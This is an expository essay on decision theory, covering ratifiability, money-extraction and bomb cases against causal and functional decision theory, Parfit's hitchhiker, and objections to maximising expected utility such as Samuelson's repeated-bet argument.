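James Joyce replied in 2012 that Paul has stopped calculating too soon. Paul's inclination to push is evidence about whether he is a psychopath, he can get this evidence without giving anything up, and he should take it into account before he acts.

If Paul thinks he will push the button with probability t, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9t, and the expected utility of pushing is 4.5 − 99t. At t = 0, pushing looks better than not pushing. As he becomes more confident that he will push, the expected utility of pushing falls. It reaches zero at t = 1/22, when he thinks he has a 1 in 11 chance of being a psychopath and is indifferent between pushing and not pushing.

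Plommer reconstructs the argument for stopping only there. Suppose the man in Damascus gives himself a 25% chance of going to Aleppo. He then values Aleppo at 745 and Damascus at 255, but thinks he will probably choose Damascus. If he also believes that he maximises expected utility, his beliefs are inconsistent. They would be consistent only if he valued the two cities equally.

Joyce holds that someone who has reached the balance point may choose either option. He accepts that as soon as the man settles on one city, he will wish he had chosen the other, but denies that this makes his choice irrational. That is easy to accept when the two cities carry the same risks, but harder in the button case, because Joyce's answer still permits Paul to push the button.

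Some causal decision theorists have looked for a rule that forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) to measure *how far* a choice falls short of being ratifiable. For each option, we suppose that the agent will take it, and subtract the alternative's causal value from the option's own. If Paul is going to push, pushing is worth −94.5 and not pushing is worth 0, a difference of −94.5. If he isn't going to push, not pushing is worth 0 and pushing is worth 4.5, a difference of only −4.5, so he should not push. When Aleppo costs 1, the differences are −981 for going and −979 for staying, so the man should stay.

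These answers match most people's judgements, and the rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has the best prospects given what taking it reveals. In 2024 he and Rhys Borchert argued more generally that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

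Schwarz considers a different response, that a decision theory should recommend a state of mind rather than an act. In an unstable problem, it would recommend being undecided to the right degree. This describes where Paul's deliberation should end, but it doesn't settle whether he should press the button.

### Whether a chooser can predict herself

All these calculations give the agent a probability for her own act. Isaac Levi thought this was a mistake. He held that someone who is still deliberating has no degree of belief about what she will do. He rejected both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory for allowing such beliefs.

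Joyce answered in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't need probabilities for the agent's own acts. Only an evidential decision theorist has to divide by the probability of the act.

He also thought that a deliberator may have degrees of belief about her own acts. One reason to doubt this is that we usually measure a degree of belief by the bets a person would accept, and a bet on going to Aleppo would give the man a reason to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that warms the liquid it is measuring. The bet distorts the measurement, but this doesn't show that the man had no degree of belief to measure. In 2007 Joyce added that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on her past record, since her decision is new evidence about what she will do.

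Levi's view would remove x from the calculation, but the man would still need a probability that Death is in Aleppo. Suppose he uses 0.4, because Death has met 40% of previous travellers there. Aleppo is then worth 600 and Damascus 400, and the advice no longer shifts while he deliberates. But once he has decided to go to Aleppo, he can see that the 0.4 is out of date. So leaving out beliefs about his own act postpones the difficulty until he has chosen.

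### Tossing a coin for it

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius disagreed with Joyce about regret. He held that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, a principle he named after Edith Piaf. Choosing either city outright violates this principle, so he allowed the man to make a *mixed* choice, which assigns a probability to each act.

Arntzenius took his account of deliberation from Skyrms and applied it to causal expected utilities. The man leans further towards any city that is better than his present mixture of inclinations, updating his beliefs about Death as he does so, and stops when neither city is better than the mixture. If the costs are equal, he stops when he is equally inclined towards both cities, and can then choose as if by tossing a fair coin.

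Tossing a coin works if Death can foresee that the man will toss it but not how it will land. The man survives half the time wherever Death waits, so the toss is worth 500. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, each city is also worth 500, and he has no reason to change his mind. Evidential and timeless decision theorists would recommend the coin even more strongly, because they compare 500 with 10.

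Plommer objects that Death is supposed to foresee where the man will be, not just the odds he sets. If tossing a coin gave him an even chance of surviving, the story would lose its point, which is that nobody cheats Death. And if Death predicts where the coin sends him with 99% accuracy, a man who tosses it has a 1% chance of surviving, so the toss is worth 10.

Arntzenius had assumed that the value of a mixed choice is the average of the values of the acts it might lead to, which here is 500. Plommer shows what is wrong with this assumption using a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are coming from an animal shelter. They are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you agree to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100. In the same way, the coin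 nearly always sends the man to the city where Death is waiting.

Once the man has decided to toss the coin, going straight to either city is worth 500 to him and tossing is worth 10, so he regrets this decision too. Plommer proves that no mixed choice, whatever its odds, is ratifiable in such a case, as long as the prediction is equally reliable however the agent arrives at his act. Paul's mixed choice, to push with probability 1/22, is worth about −4.3, while pushing and not pushing are each worth 0.

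Someone might object that a die roll can't be evidence about Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that pushing would then not be evidence that Paul is a psychopath, which contradicts the description of the problem. But this reply makes the examples stranger. A person who knows that a fair coin will probably send him to Death has something like foreknowledge. Gallow excluded such foreknowledge when proving that the main versions of causal decision theory agree, so it isn't obvious that these versions all assign the toss a value of 10.

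Plommer concludes, much as Joyce does, that the man should deliberate until the cities look equally good and then choose one outright. He can't be required to make a ratifiable choice, because none is available. But as soon as he expects to carry out his choice, he will again prefer the other city, and Plommer admits that this leaves it unclear how the man could ever settle on one.

### A seller who knows her customer

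The man in Damascus has no good options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a problem in which the agent has a safe option, but causal decision theory tells him to refuse it. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. A buyer, who values money linearly, can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. Her prediction is right 75% of the time.

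Whichever box he buys contains $3 only if she was wrong, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Evidential and timeless decision theorists therefore tell him not to buy a box.

A buyer who follows causal decision theory starts from his beliefs about the seller's prediction, which he can no longer affect. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

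Joyce's requirement doesn't help here, because the proof holds for any probabilities the buyer might have, including those he reaches after taking account of his own inclinations. If he ends up evenly divided between the boxes and sure that the seller foresaw a purchase, each box still looks $0.50 better than buying nothing.

The two-boxers' excuse that they made the best of a poor pair of boxes is also less convincing here, because the buyer could have declined to buy without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller has a motive to set up this situation, whereas nobody profits by offering people Newcomb's problem.

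They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The buyer knows that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He can't bind himself to refuse both boxes, and he expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Even an evidential decision theorist would pay on Monday if she knew that she would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday, so the fault seems to lie in Tuesday's choice.

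### Causal replies to the seller

The seller can make money with any accuracy above one half by adjusting the prize, so it isn't enough for a causal decision theorist to deny that anyone can predict him very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box. At least one purchase still has a causal expected value of $0.05 or more, but the buyer loses about $0.055 on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

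The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer makes $0.50 on average. However, causal decision theory never ranks the coin strictly above the better box, so a buyer who settles ties alphabetically follows the theory and still loses money. The seller could also watch and empty both boxes if the buyer takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so under the theory, the buyer should pick a box without it.

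Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help a buyer who has no coin to flip, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy nothing, he should expect both boxes to be full, and so he will want to buy one.

He could instead choose a plan for both days and keep to it. Buying nothing is better than paying $0.20 to cancel, so he avoids the certain loss. But planning doesn't help a buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer. It also makes his later choices depend on trivial earlier ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the plan she would have chosen on Thursday, she takes one box, but only because she had a decision to make about the peppermint.

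A loss of influence over the boxes' contents can't justify the buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller filled the boxes before Monday. Other causal decision theorists might compare the buyer with a two-boxer who would have paid, before the prediction, to become a one-boxer, but that two-boxer has since lost her influence over the contents.

The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss is to give the buyer several sets of probabilities. According to one set, the first box is probably empty, and according to another, the second box is. If he judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst, he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he no longer ranks acts by a single average, so the repair changes the averaging rule as well as the probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the case is a "devastating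 counterexample" to the orthodox theory. That seems right for a causal decision theorist who has definite probabilities and no hidden coin.

### Which theories escape

The three theories disagree about the seller's boxes only because they multiply the $3 by different probabilities. The objections based on Death in Damascus and the button also concern how causal decision theorists arrive at their probabilities, and are no reason to stop maximising expected utility.

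Evidential decision theory avoids all three objections, since a probability given an act need not change when the agent becomes more inclined to choose that act. Evidential decision theorists who use the tickle defence are less protected from these objections. If Paul's knowledge of his own urges puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5% whether he pushes or not, the evidential value of pushing is also 4.5.

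Timeless decision theory escapes the objections about Death and the seller because both predict the output of the agent's computation. Whether it escapes the objection about the button depends on what psychopathy is. If psychopathy is an inborn condition that merely makes people likely to push, it is like the politician's likeability, and Paul's output doesn't affect it. A timeless decision theorist then has the same figure as a causal one, 4.5 − 99t, which shifts during the choice. She gets a steady answer only if being a psychopath partly consists in having a way of deciding that outputs "push".

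## The bomb in plain view: choosing a policy before looking

Unlike the man in Damascus, who has to guess where Death is waiting, the woman in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has nothing to guess. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100.

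A predictor, long dead, simulated the woman to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left box; otherwise, the left box stayed empty. The predictor's error rate was only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). In a note, the predictor explained that she had predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The woman is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

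Causal decision theorists tell her to take the right box, because taking the left one would kill her. Evidential decision theorists agree, since she is sure to die given that she sees a bomb in the left box and takes that box. Functional decision theorists tell her to take the left box, because if her decision procedure output "left" here, the simulation would have taken the left box too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

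MacAskill thinks this advice breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this rule, someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. In reply to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of what she sees, he argues that a similar rule for near-certainty would also rule out the left box.

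### Ranking policies by the earlier odds

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do for each thing the agent might observe. On the functional view, the woman should find the policy with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities from before she looked, and then follow it, whatever she sees. Under both of her serious policies, she takes the left box if it is empty, so they differ only in what she does if she sees a bomb.

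| If she sees a bomb, she takes | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the left box | no bomb, so she loses nothing | bomb, so she burns to death |
| the right box | bomb, so she pays $100 | no bomb, so she loses nothing |

Suppose this death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, and she values money linearly. The first policy costs her D ÷ 10²⁴ on average and the second costs almost exactly $100, so the first is better unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, she should take the left box whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

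A causal decision theorist can accept that people with the first policy nearly always keep their $100. But she updates on the bomb before she calculates, so she compares D with $100. Both sides rank options by expected utility but disagree about whether to use the probabilities from before or after the woman looked.

Someone who follows a policy can still learn from experience. MacAskill imagines a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He objects that if she maximises expected utility using her earlier probabilities, she should still eat avocado. Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory in comments on MacAskill's essay, replies that the best policy was always to eat whichever she turned out to like. For most decisions, following the best policy leads to the same act as updating on what one has learned. The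 two can differ when someone predicts how the agent would respond to seeing something and uses that prediction to decide whether she sees it.

Dai's updateless decision theory also ranks policies by the earlier probabilities. The basic idea of timeless decision theory does not specify whether to update first. If the woman updates on the bomb and holds it fixed while she compares outputs, she takes the right box. So would anyone who follows what MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT.

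Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out for functional decision theory, because their equation uses an observation only to select which output to vary. They would prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, though this would make no difference to the cases in their paper.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case where choosing a policy looks much more sensible. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

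Once he is in the city, a causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential decision theorist agrees, because the man already knows that he is safe, and the news that he pays would only mean that he is $1,000 poorer. If he knows in the desert that he will reason like this, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. The expected costs of his two policies are:

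- paying on arrival: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990
- not paying: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Paying is the better policy if the driver predicts correctly even slightly more than half the time. A functional decision theorist therefore pays, and usually survives. A timeless decision theorist who updated on his safe arrival would keep the money, so the driver would usually have predicted this and left him to die in the desert.

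Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who would pay the driver should also take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The player who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 is like the hitchhiker who pays after his rescue. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid danger in the desert, or a sense that betraying a rescuer is wrong, explains the difference. If the second explanation is right, the hitchhiker case supports their argument less than it seems to, because a causal decision theorist who cares about keeping promises will also pay.

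The hitchhiker's position also differs from the woman's because he pays after receiving the benefit his policy was meant to secure. She sees a bomb that her policy was meant to prevent, and if she follows the policy, she dies having received nothing in return.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a similar result in a case of blackmail. A blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, which would cost her victim $1,000,000, unless he pays her $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that he will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A victim who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. One who would refuse loses 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, and loses the $1,000,000. He would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

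Schwarz calls advice of this kind "insane". In his version, the victim can escape ruin by paying one dollar and will never be in a similar situation again. People who refuse to pay seldom receive threats, but Schwarz says this is irrelevant because this victim has already received one.

### What the simulation saw

One reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that it doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. If she sees an empty left box, she will take it, whatever the real woman would do on seeing a bomb. If the real woman then sees a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake, and no policy for responding to bombs could have prevented it. In that case, functional decision theorists would tell the real woman to take the right box. They recommend the left box only if the simulated woman sees a bomb too.

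But in that case the woman can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is simulated, because the simulation will end as soon as she has chosen, but that taking the left box will kill her if she is real. She therefore takes the right box. The same reader thought that updateless decision theory can't accommodate such selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another reader objected that even a selfish woman would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. The first reader agreed, but didn't see how to fault a woman who had made no such commitment and now wanted to live.

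The recommendation also depends on how the predictor worked. MacAskill notes that one could predict choices in Newcomb's problem from nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor doesn't run anything like the player's reasoning, so he expects functional decision theorists to treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes. He then imagines changing the case in tiny steps, from a mere correlation to a full prediction. At some step, functional decision theorists must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter. In a similar series for the bomb, the recommendation would change from paying $100 to burning to death at one small step.

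Demski answers that every expected utility maximiser switches acts at some threshold, for instance when the value of one act rises just above another's. At an ordinary threshold, however, the agent regards the two acts as almost equally good. A functional decision theorist can say this of her own threshold only if she lets the link between her choice and the prediction weaken gradually, and nobody has yet given a rule for measuring how strong the link is.

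### Is it like losing a bet?

In his main reply to MacAskill, Demski compares the woman to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and loses. The loss doesn't show that he was wrong to accept. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how people come to face it. MacAskill's story begins with the bomb already in view, but the error rate he mentions implies that other outcomes were possible. If 10²⁴ women had the policy of taking the left box, about one would burn to death and the rest would keep their $100, whereas nearly all of them would pay if their policy were to take the right box.

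An important difference between the gambler and the woman is that he can't withdraw his stake after the dice have fallen, while she can still save her life for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can still cancel the bet for a small fee. He may have been wise to accept the bet, but that alone gives him no reason not to cancel it.

Schwarz observes that we can measure success in two ways. Those who take the right box do far better among people who see a bomb, but those who would take the left box do slightly better on average among all the people whom the predictor simulates. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second measure, but only for "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do or would do and not on which theory they follow. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and MacAskill thinks this makes their claim weak.

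Demski says the claim is precise for one-player games that can be drawn as a tree of choices and chance events. In these games, functional decision theorists choose the strategy with the highest expected utility at the start, while causal decision theorists also require it to be best from every later point. This clarifies what functional decision theorists maximise, but it doesn't show that someone who has reached a later point should still judge her options from the start.

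### Acts, procedures and commitments

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which acts are right, from a *decision procedure*, which a person uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria of rightness for acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares point to the winnings of people who follow their theory, they seem to be recommending a decision procedure.

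If so, MacAskill thinks their case is still weak, because the best procedure depends on the world one lives in. Nobody should adopt functional decision theory in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. No human brain can constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for a person would consist mostly of rough rules.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global causal decision theory, which applies causal expected utility to characters and rules as well as to acts. On this view, the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, if he can, although paying is the wrong act once he reaches the city. Demski replies that judging procedures separately from acts does not remove the conflict, because causal decision theorists would still often want to switch procedures before a future problem, and functional decision theorists would not. Demski expects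 the best procedure to lead to the best acts. MacAskill rejects that expectation and cites utilitarians who do more good by following simple rules than by calculating the good each act would do.

Recent work on functional decision theory shows little agreement. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory on the grounds that the same decision procedure underlies both the choice and the prediction. An updateful theorist can accept this and still take the right box, so it is not enough to justify taking the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), objects that the theory is too vague to give real recommendations, and that those it supposedly gives are "extremely implausible on their face".

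A defender could concede that taking the left box is irrational, and claim only that it would have been wise to commit to taking it. Causal decision theorists would agree if the woman could have committed herself before the prediction. But if the predictor died before she was born, no commitment of hers could have affected the prediction, so they would see no reason for her to make one.

Meacham proposed a rule that makes the retreat unnecessary, because it applies to acts directly. He called it committal decision theory in his 2009 draft, and later cohesive decision theory. The agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. To work this out, she considers complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face, and ranks them by

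the sum, over all possible worlds w, of c(w : S) × u(w),

where S is a strategy, and c and u are her *initial* degrees of belief and utilities. She doesn't need willpower or foresight, and she need not have made any actual commitment.

As in his general formula for expected utility, c(w : S) can be evidential or causal. On the evidential reading, the woman takes the left box. On the causal reading, she takes the right one if the prediction came before she had any beliefs, because none of her strategies could have influenced it. Ranking strategies in advance therefore recommends the left box only if she also supposes that the prediction varies with her strategy.

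Meacham was answering Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that a decision theory is not at fault when its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves. On their view, the hitchhiker's death shows how useful it would be for him to be able to bind himself. Meacham objects that this tells us only that the hitchhiker would be fine in a different situation.

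He also considers the worry that people should act on what they believe now instead of what they believed at first. He replies that if this means it is reasonable to maximise expected utility by one's present beliefs, it assumes the theory he is disputing. He admits that his rule has some strange results. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best complete strategy is to go and stay sober, so by his rule she should go.

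## One bet and a thousand bets: the objection to averaging

The disputes so far have been about which probabilities belong in the expected utility formula. In *Against Expected Utility*, the online author Houshalter objects to the averaging itself, arguing that maximising expected utility is best only as the number of bets approaches infinity, because gains and losses need a great many bets to cancel out. Nobody makes infinitely many bets, so in real life the rule supposedly gives worse results than some of its rivals. The essay probably dates from September 2015 or later, since it mentions an idea that Stuart_Armstrong published in *Mean of quantiles* (2015) on 9 September.

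One commenter defended "CDT", meaning classical decision theory, that is, maximising expected utility, and said that it applies to every finite decision and that there is no infinite case. Houshalter took the initials to mean causal decision theory and replied that the objection also applies to "timeless decision theory and anything else that uses EU". Despite the misunderstanding, we can check whether the reply is true.

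### A ticket with a 1% chance

Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $200 with probability 1%. The average gain is 0.01 × 200 − 1 = $1, so someone whose utility is proportional to dollars should buy it. But 99% of the people who buy a single ticket lose their dollar.

A hundred tickets with independent results cost $100, and one win pays $200. The buyer comes out ahead unless every ticket loses. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she comes out ahead about 63% of the time. With a thousand tickets, five wins only cover the cost, so she needs at least six, which she gets about 93% of the time.

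| Tickets | Expected total gain | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the gain per ticket | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $20 | $20 | 1% |
| 100 | $100 | $199 | $2 | 63% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $629 | $0.63 | 93% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1,990 | $0.20 | over 99.999% |

The standard deviation measures how far a result typically falls from its expected value. The chance of being ahead doesn't rise steadily between these rows. It drops from 86% with 199 tickets to 60% with 200, because a single win then only returns what the buyer spent.

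When the odds are longer, a buyer must make many more bets before she is likely to come out ahead. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one in a billion chance of paying $2 billion, so that the average gain is still $1. She needs about 693 million tickets for an even chance of winning at all, which would take 22 years at one ticket per second. For a 93% chance of being ahead, she would need about ten billion tickets and 317 years. Houshalter's complaint is therefore more serious for rare prizes than for common ones.

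### What the law of large numbers promises

The long-run argument rests on the *law of large numbers*. Suppose someone makes the same bet repeatedly, and the results are independent. As the number of bets grows, the probability that her average gain per bet falls within any fixed margin of the expected gain, however small, approaches 1.

The law applies to averages, not totals. In the table, as the number of tickets rises, the gain per ticket gets closer to $1, but the total strays further from its expected value in dollars. Houshalter says that with infinitely many bets at even odds you would win exactly half, but admits that this is hand-wavy. In finite runs, an exact half becomes less likely as the number of bets increases. Two tosses of a fair coin give exactly one head half the time, but two million tosses give exactly a million heads about once in 1,800 attempts.

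The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to using this law to justify maximising expected utility. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and each time the options are different. The results of repeated choices may not be independent. For example, if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. The argument also assumes that a prize adds the same amount of utility whatever else the agent has won, which is not true of money for most people. And the law does not rule out a buyer losing on every ticket for ever, although the probability of this is zero.

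Houshalter is therefore right that the law guarantees nothing to someone who buys one ticket. It also guarantees nothing to someone who buys a thousand, though her prospects are much better.

### Samuelson's colleague

Many people would refuse one risky bet but accept a hundred like it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them declined because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but he was willing to take a hundred such bets. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, which has a probability of about 99.96%.

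Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. A hundred tosses could cost him $10,000, and someone who maximises expected utility has to consider how bad such losses would be as well as how unlikely they are. Samuelson proved that if a person would refuse a bet at every level of wealth he might reach during a series of such bets, he should refuse the whole series.

The proof starts with the last toss. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the colleague would rather skip the hundredth, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. For the same reason, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

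For example, suppose his utility is always negative, and that it doubles in size with every $100 he loses and halves with every $100 he gains. If it is now −1, winning $200 would raise it to −1/4 and losing $100 would lower it to −2. The average is −1.125, so he refuses. The proportions are the same at any level of wealth, so each further toss multiplies his expected utility by 1.125. A hundred tosses would bring it to about −130,000. He would almost certainly be richer afterwards, but the rare runs of bad luck would lower his utility enough to outweigh that.

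Samuelson's colleague may have had a different utility function. In a footnote, Samuelson warns that his theorem doesn't cover someone who would accept the single bet if he were richer. Suppose a dollar below the colleague's present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to him as a dollar above it. One toss then changes his expected utility by 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two tosses change it by 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25, so he accepts them. Both choices follow the averaging rule and match his remark about feeling losses more than gains.

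Economists still disagree about how common such preferences are. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets that one would refuse singly is consistent with maximising expected utility, and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, defends a version of Samuelson's conclusion for people who mind a given risk less as they get richer. If a woman's utility is minus one divided by her wealth in dollars, she needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once, and at least $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Part of this increase is because eleven losses would cost her $1,100, and this utility function makes ruin infinitely bad.

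Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to *divide* the risk, and should have asked for a hundred bets in which he would win $2 or lose $1. On the first utility function above, these would raise his expected utility from −1 to about −0.71, so he should accept them. Similarly, an insurance company that insures twice as many ships doubles its greatest possible loss, but its owners can each face less risk if they share the business with more people. Likewise, if a thousand people each buy one of the $1 tickets and agree to share the winnings, each has a 93% chance of making a profit.

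Samuelson assumed that his colleague wanted to maximise expected utility, so his theorem can't persuade someone who rejects that aim. But the theorem helps to locate the disagreement with Houshalter. The long-run argument assumes that the utilities of separate bets add up. If they do, a thousand tickets have a thousand times the expected utility of one, so the averaging rule recommends buying a thousand only if it also recommends buying one. Someone whose utilities add up in this way must therefore reject the averaging rule if they want to refuse one ticket but buy a thousand.

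### Why the objection applies to all three theories

Suppose a woman can buy a single lottery ticket. Buying it is no evidence about whether it will win, and nobody has predicted her choice or is running a copy of her reasoning. Causal, evidential and timeless decision theorists must then give her the same advice, as a short proof shows.

Let K stand for any of Lewis's dependency hypotheses about what her act would cause. For any outcome O and act A, consider

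the sum, over all K, of P(K) × P(O given K and A).

An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of O given A. By the laws of probability, this is the sum above with P(K given A) in place of P(K). Her act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so P(K given A) equals P(K) and the two sums are equal.

A causal decision theorist weights the hypotheses by P(K) from the start. For each K, she uses the chance that O would follow if the agent did A. If the agent has no inside information about how chancy events will turn out, this chance equals P(O given K and A), and the result is again the sum above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives essentially these two conditions for evidential and causal decision theory to agree.

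A timeless decision theorist sets the output of the agent's computation to A. Nothing else runs or predicts that computation, so the only arrow from its output leads to the agent's act. Each hypothesis K therefore keeps its old probability, and the only further changes are those the act would cause. This gives the same sum, and functional decision theorists get it in the same way.

Each outcome thus has the same probability under all three theories, so each act has the same expected utility under all three, whatever the agent's utilities are. For the ticket, each theory gives 0.01 × 199 + 0.99 × (−1) = 1. If averaging these two numbers is a mistake, all three theories make it. Houshalter was therefore right about how widely the objection applies, though this doesn't show that the objection succeeds.

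If the proof's conditions don't hold, the theories could disagree, as they did about the seller's boxes. This could happen if the organiser of the lottery predicted who would buy a ticket and gave those people losing ones. It could also happen if the woman were to get the same offer tomorrow and reason the same way, because her later self would then count as a copy of her. But Houshalter's complaint is most persuasive for a single bet, which the proof covers.

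### Whether expected utility needs the long run

Some people defend expected utility by appealing to the long run, although a reader of Houshalter's essay objected that nobody does. The mathematician William Feller gave a version of this argument in 1968, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes it among the arguments for the rule. *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal* is a debate about the same question. One side accepts the calculation only under certain conditions, including that we can repeat many trials, while the other holds that maximising expected utility is always best.

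However, decision theorists usually rely on a different argument, which starts from conditions on preferences such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These conditions apply even to someone who gambles only once. If that argument works, it doesn't matter that the long-run argument fails. Houshalter knows this and rejects one of the conditions, the independence axiom, which the Allais choices will test.

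Houshalter also claims that maximising expected utility gives worse results in practice. When a commenter asked what "guaranteed to be optimal" would mean, Houshalter answered that with finitely many bets, any method might lose every time. We can therefore call one method best only after choosing a criterion, such as the mean or the median of the possible results. Buying the single ticket is better than refusing it if we use the mean, but worse if we count only how often the buyer loses.

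Samuelson considered a rule based on such counting, under which you prefer whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Following it, you would refuse one ticket but buy a thousand, as many people would. But you would also accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would want.

The rule can also lead to circular preferences. Compare doing nothing with these two independent gambles:

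| | Probability 51% | Probability 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | win $1 | lose $100 |
| Gamble Z | lose $1 | win $100 |

The rule ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z, because in each case the first option is more likely than not to do better. But it also ranks Z above X, because Z does better unless X wins its $1 and Z loses its $1, which happens only about 26% of the time. So a ticket's 99% chance of losing can't settle the matter by itself. Houshalter's own proposal, to rank options by their median result, avoids this circle because it gives each option a single score.

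### Utility and the willingness to gamble

Another reply is that Houshalter has misunderstood what utility is. VincentYu, a commenter, says that a utility function is by definition whatever a rational agent maximises the expectation of, and that it has nothing to do with repeated bets. *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2* (Vaniver, 2015) gives a similar reason for using the mean instead of the median.

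In this strict usage, a rescuer who prefers saving ten people to a 1% chance of saving 2,000 can still be maximising expected utility, and so can someone who refuses the ticket. For example, a woman whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth should refuse the ticket if she has $50, and should buy it only if she has about $80 or more.

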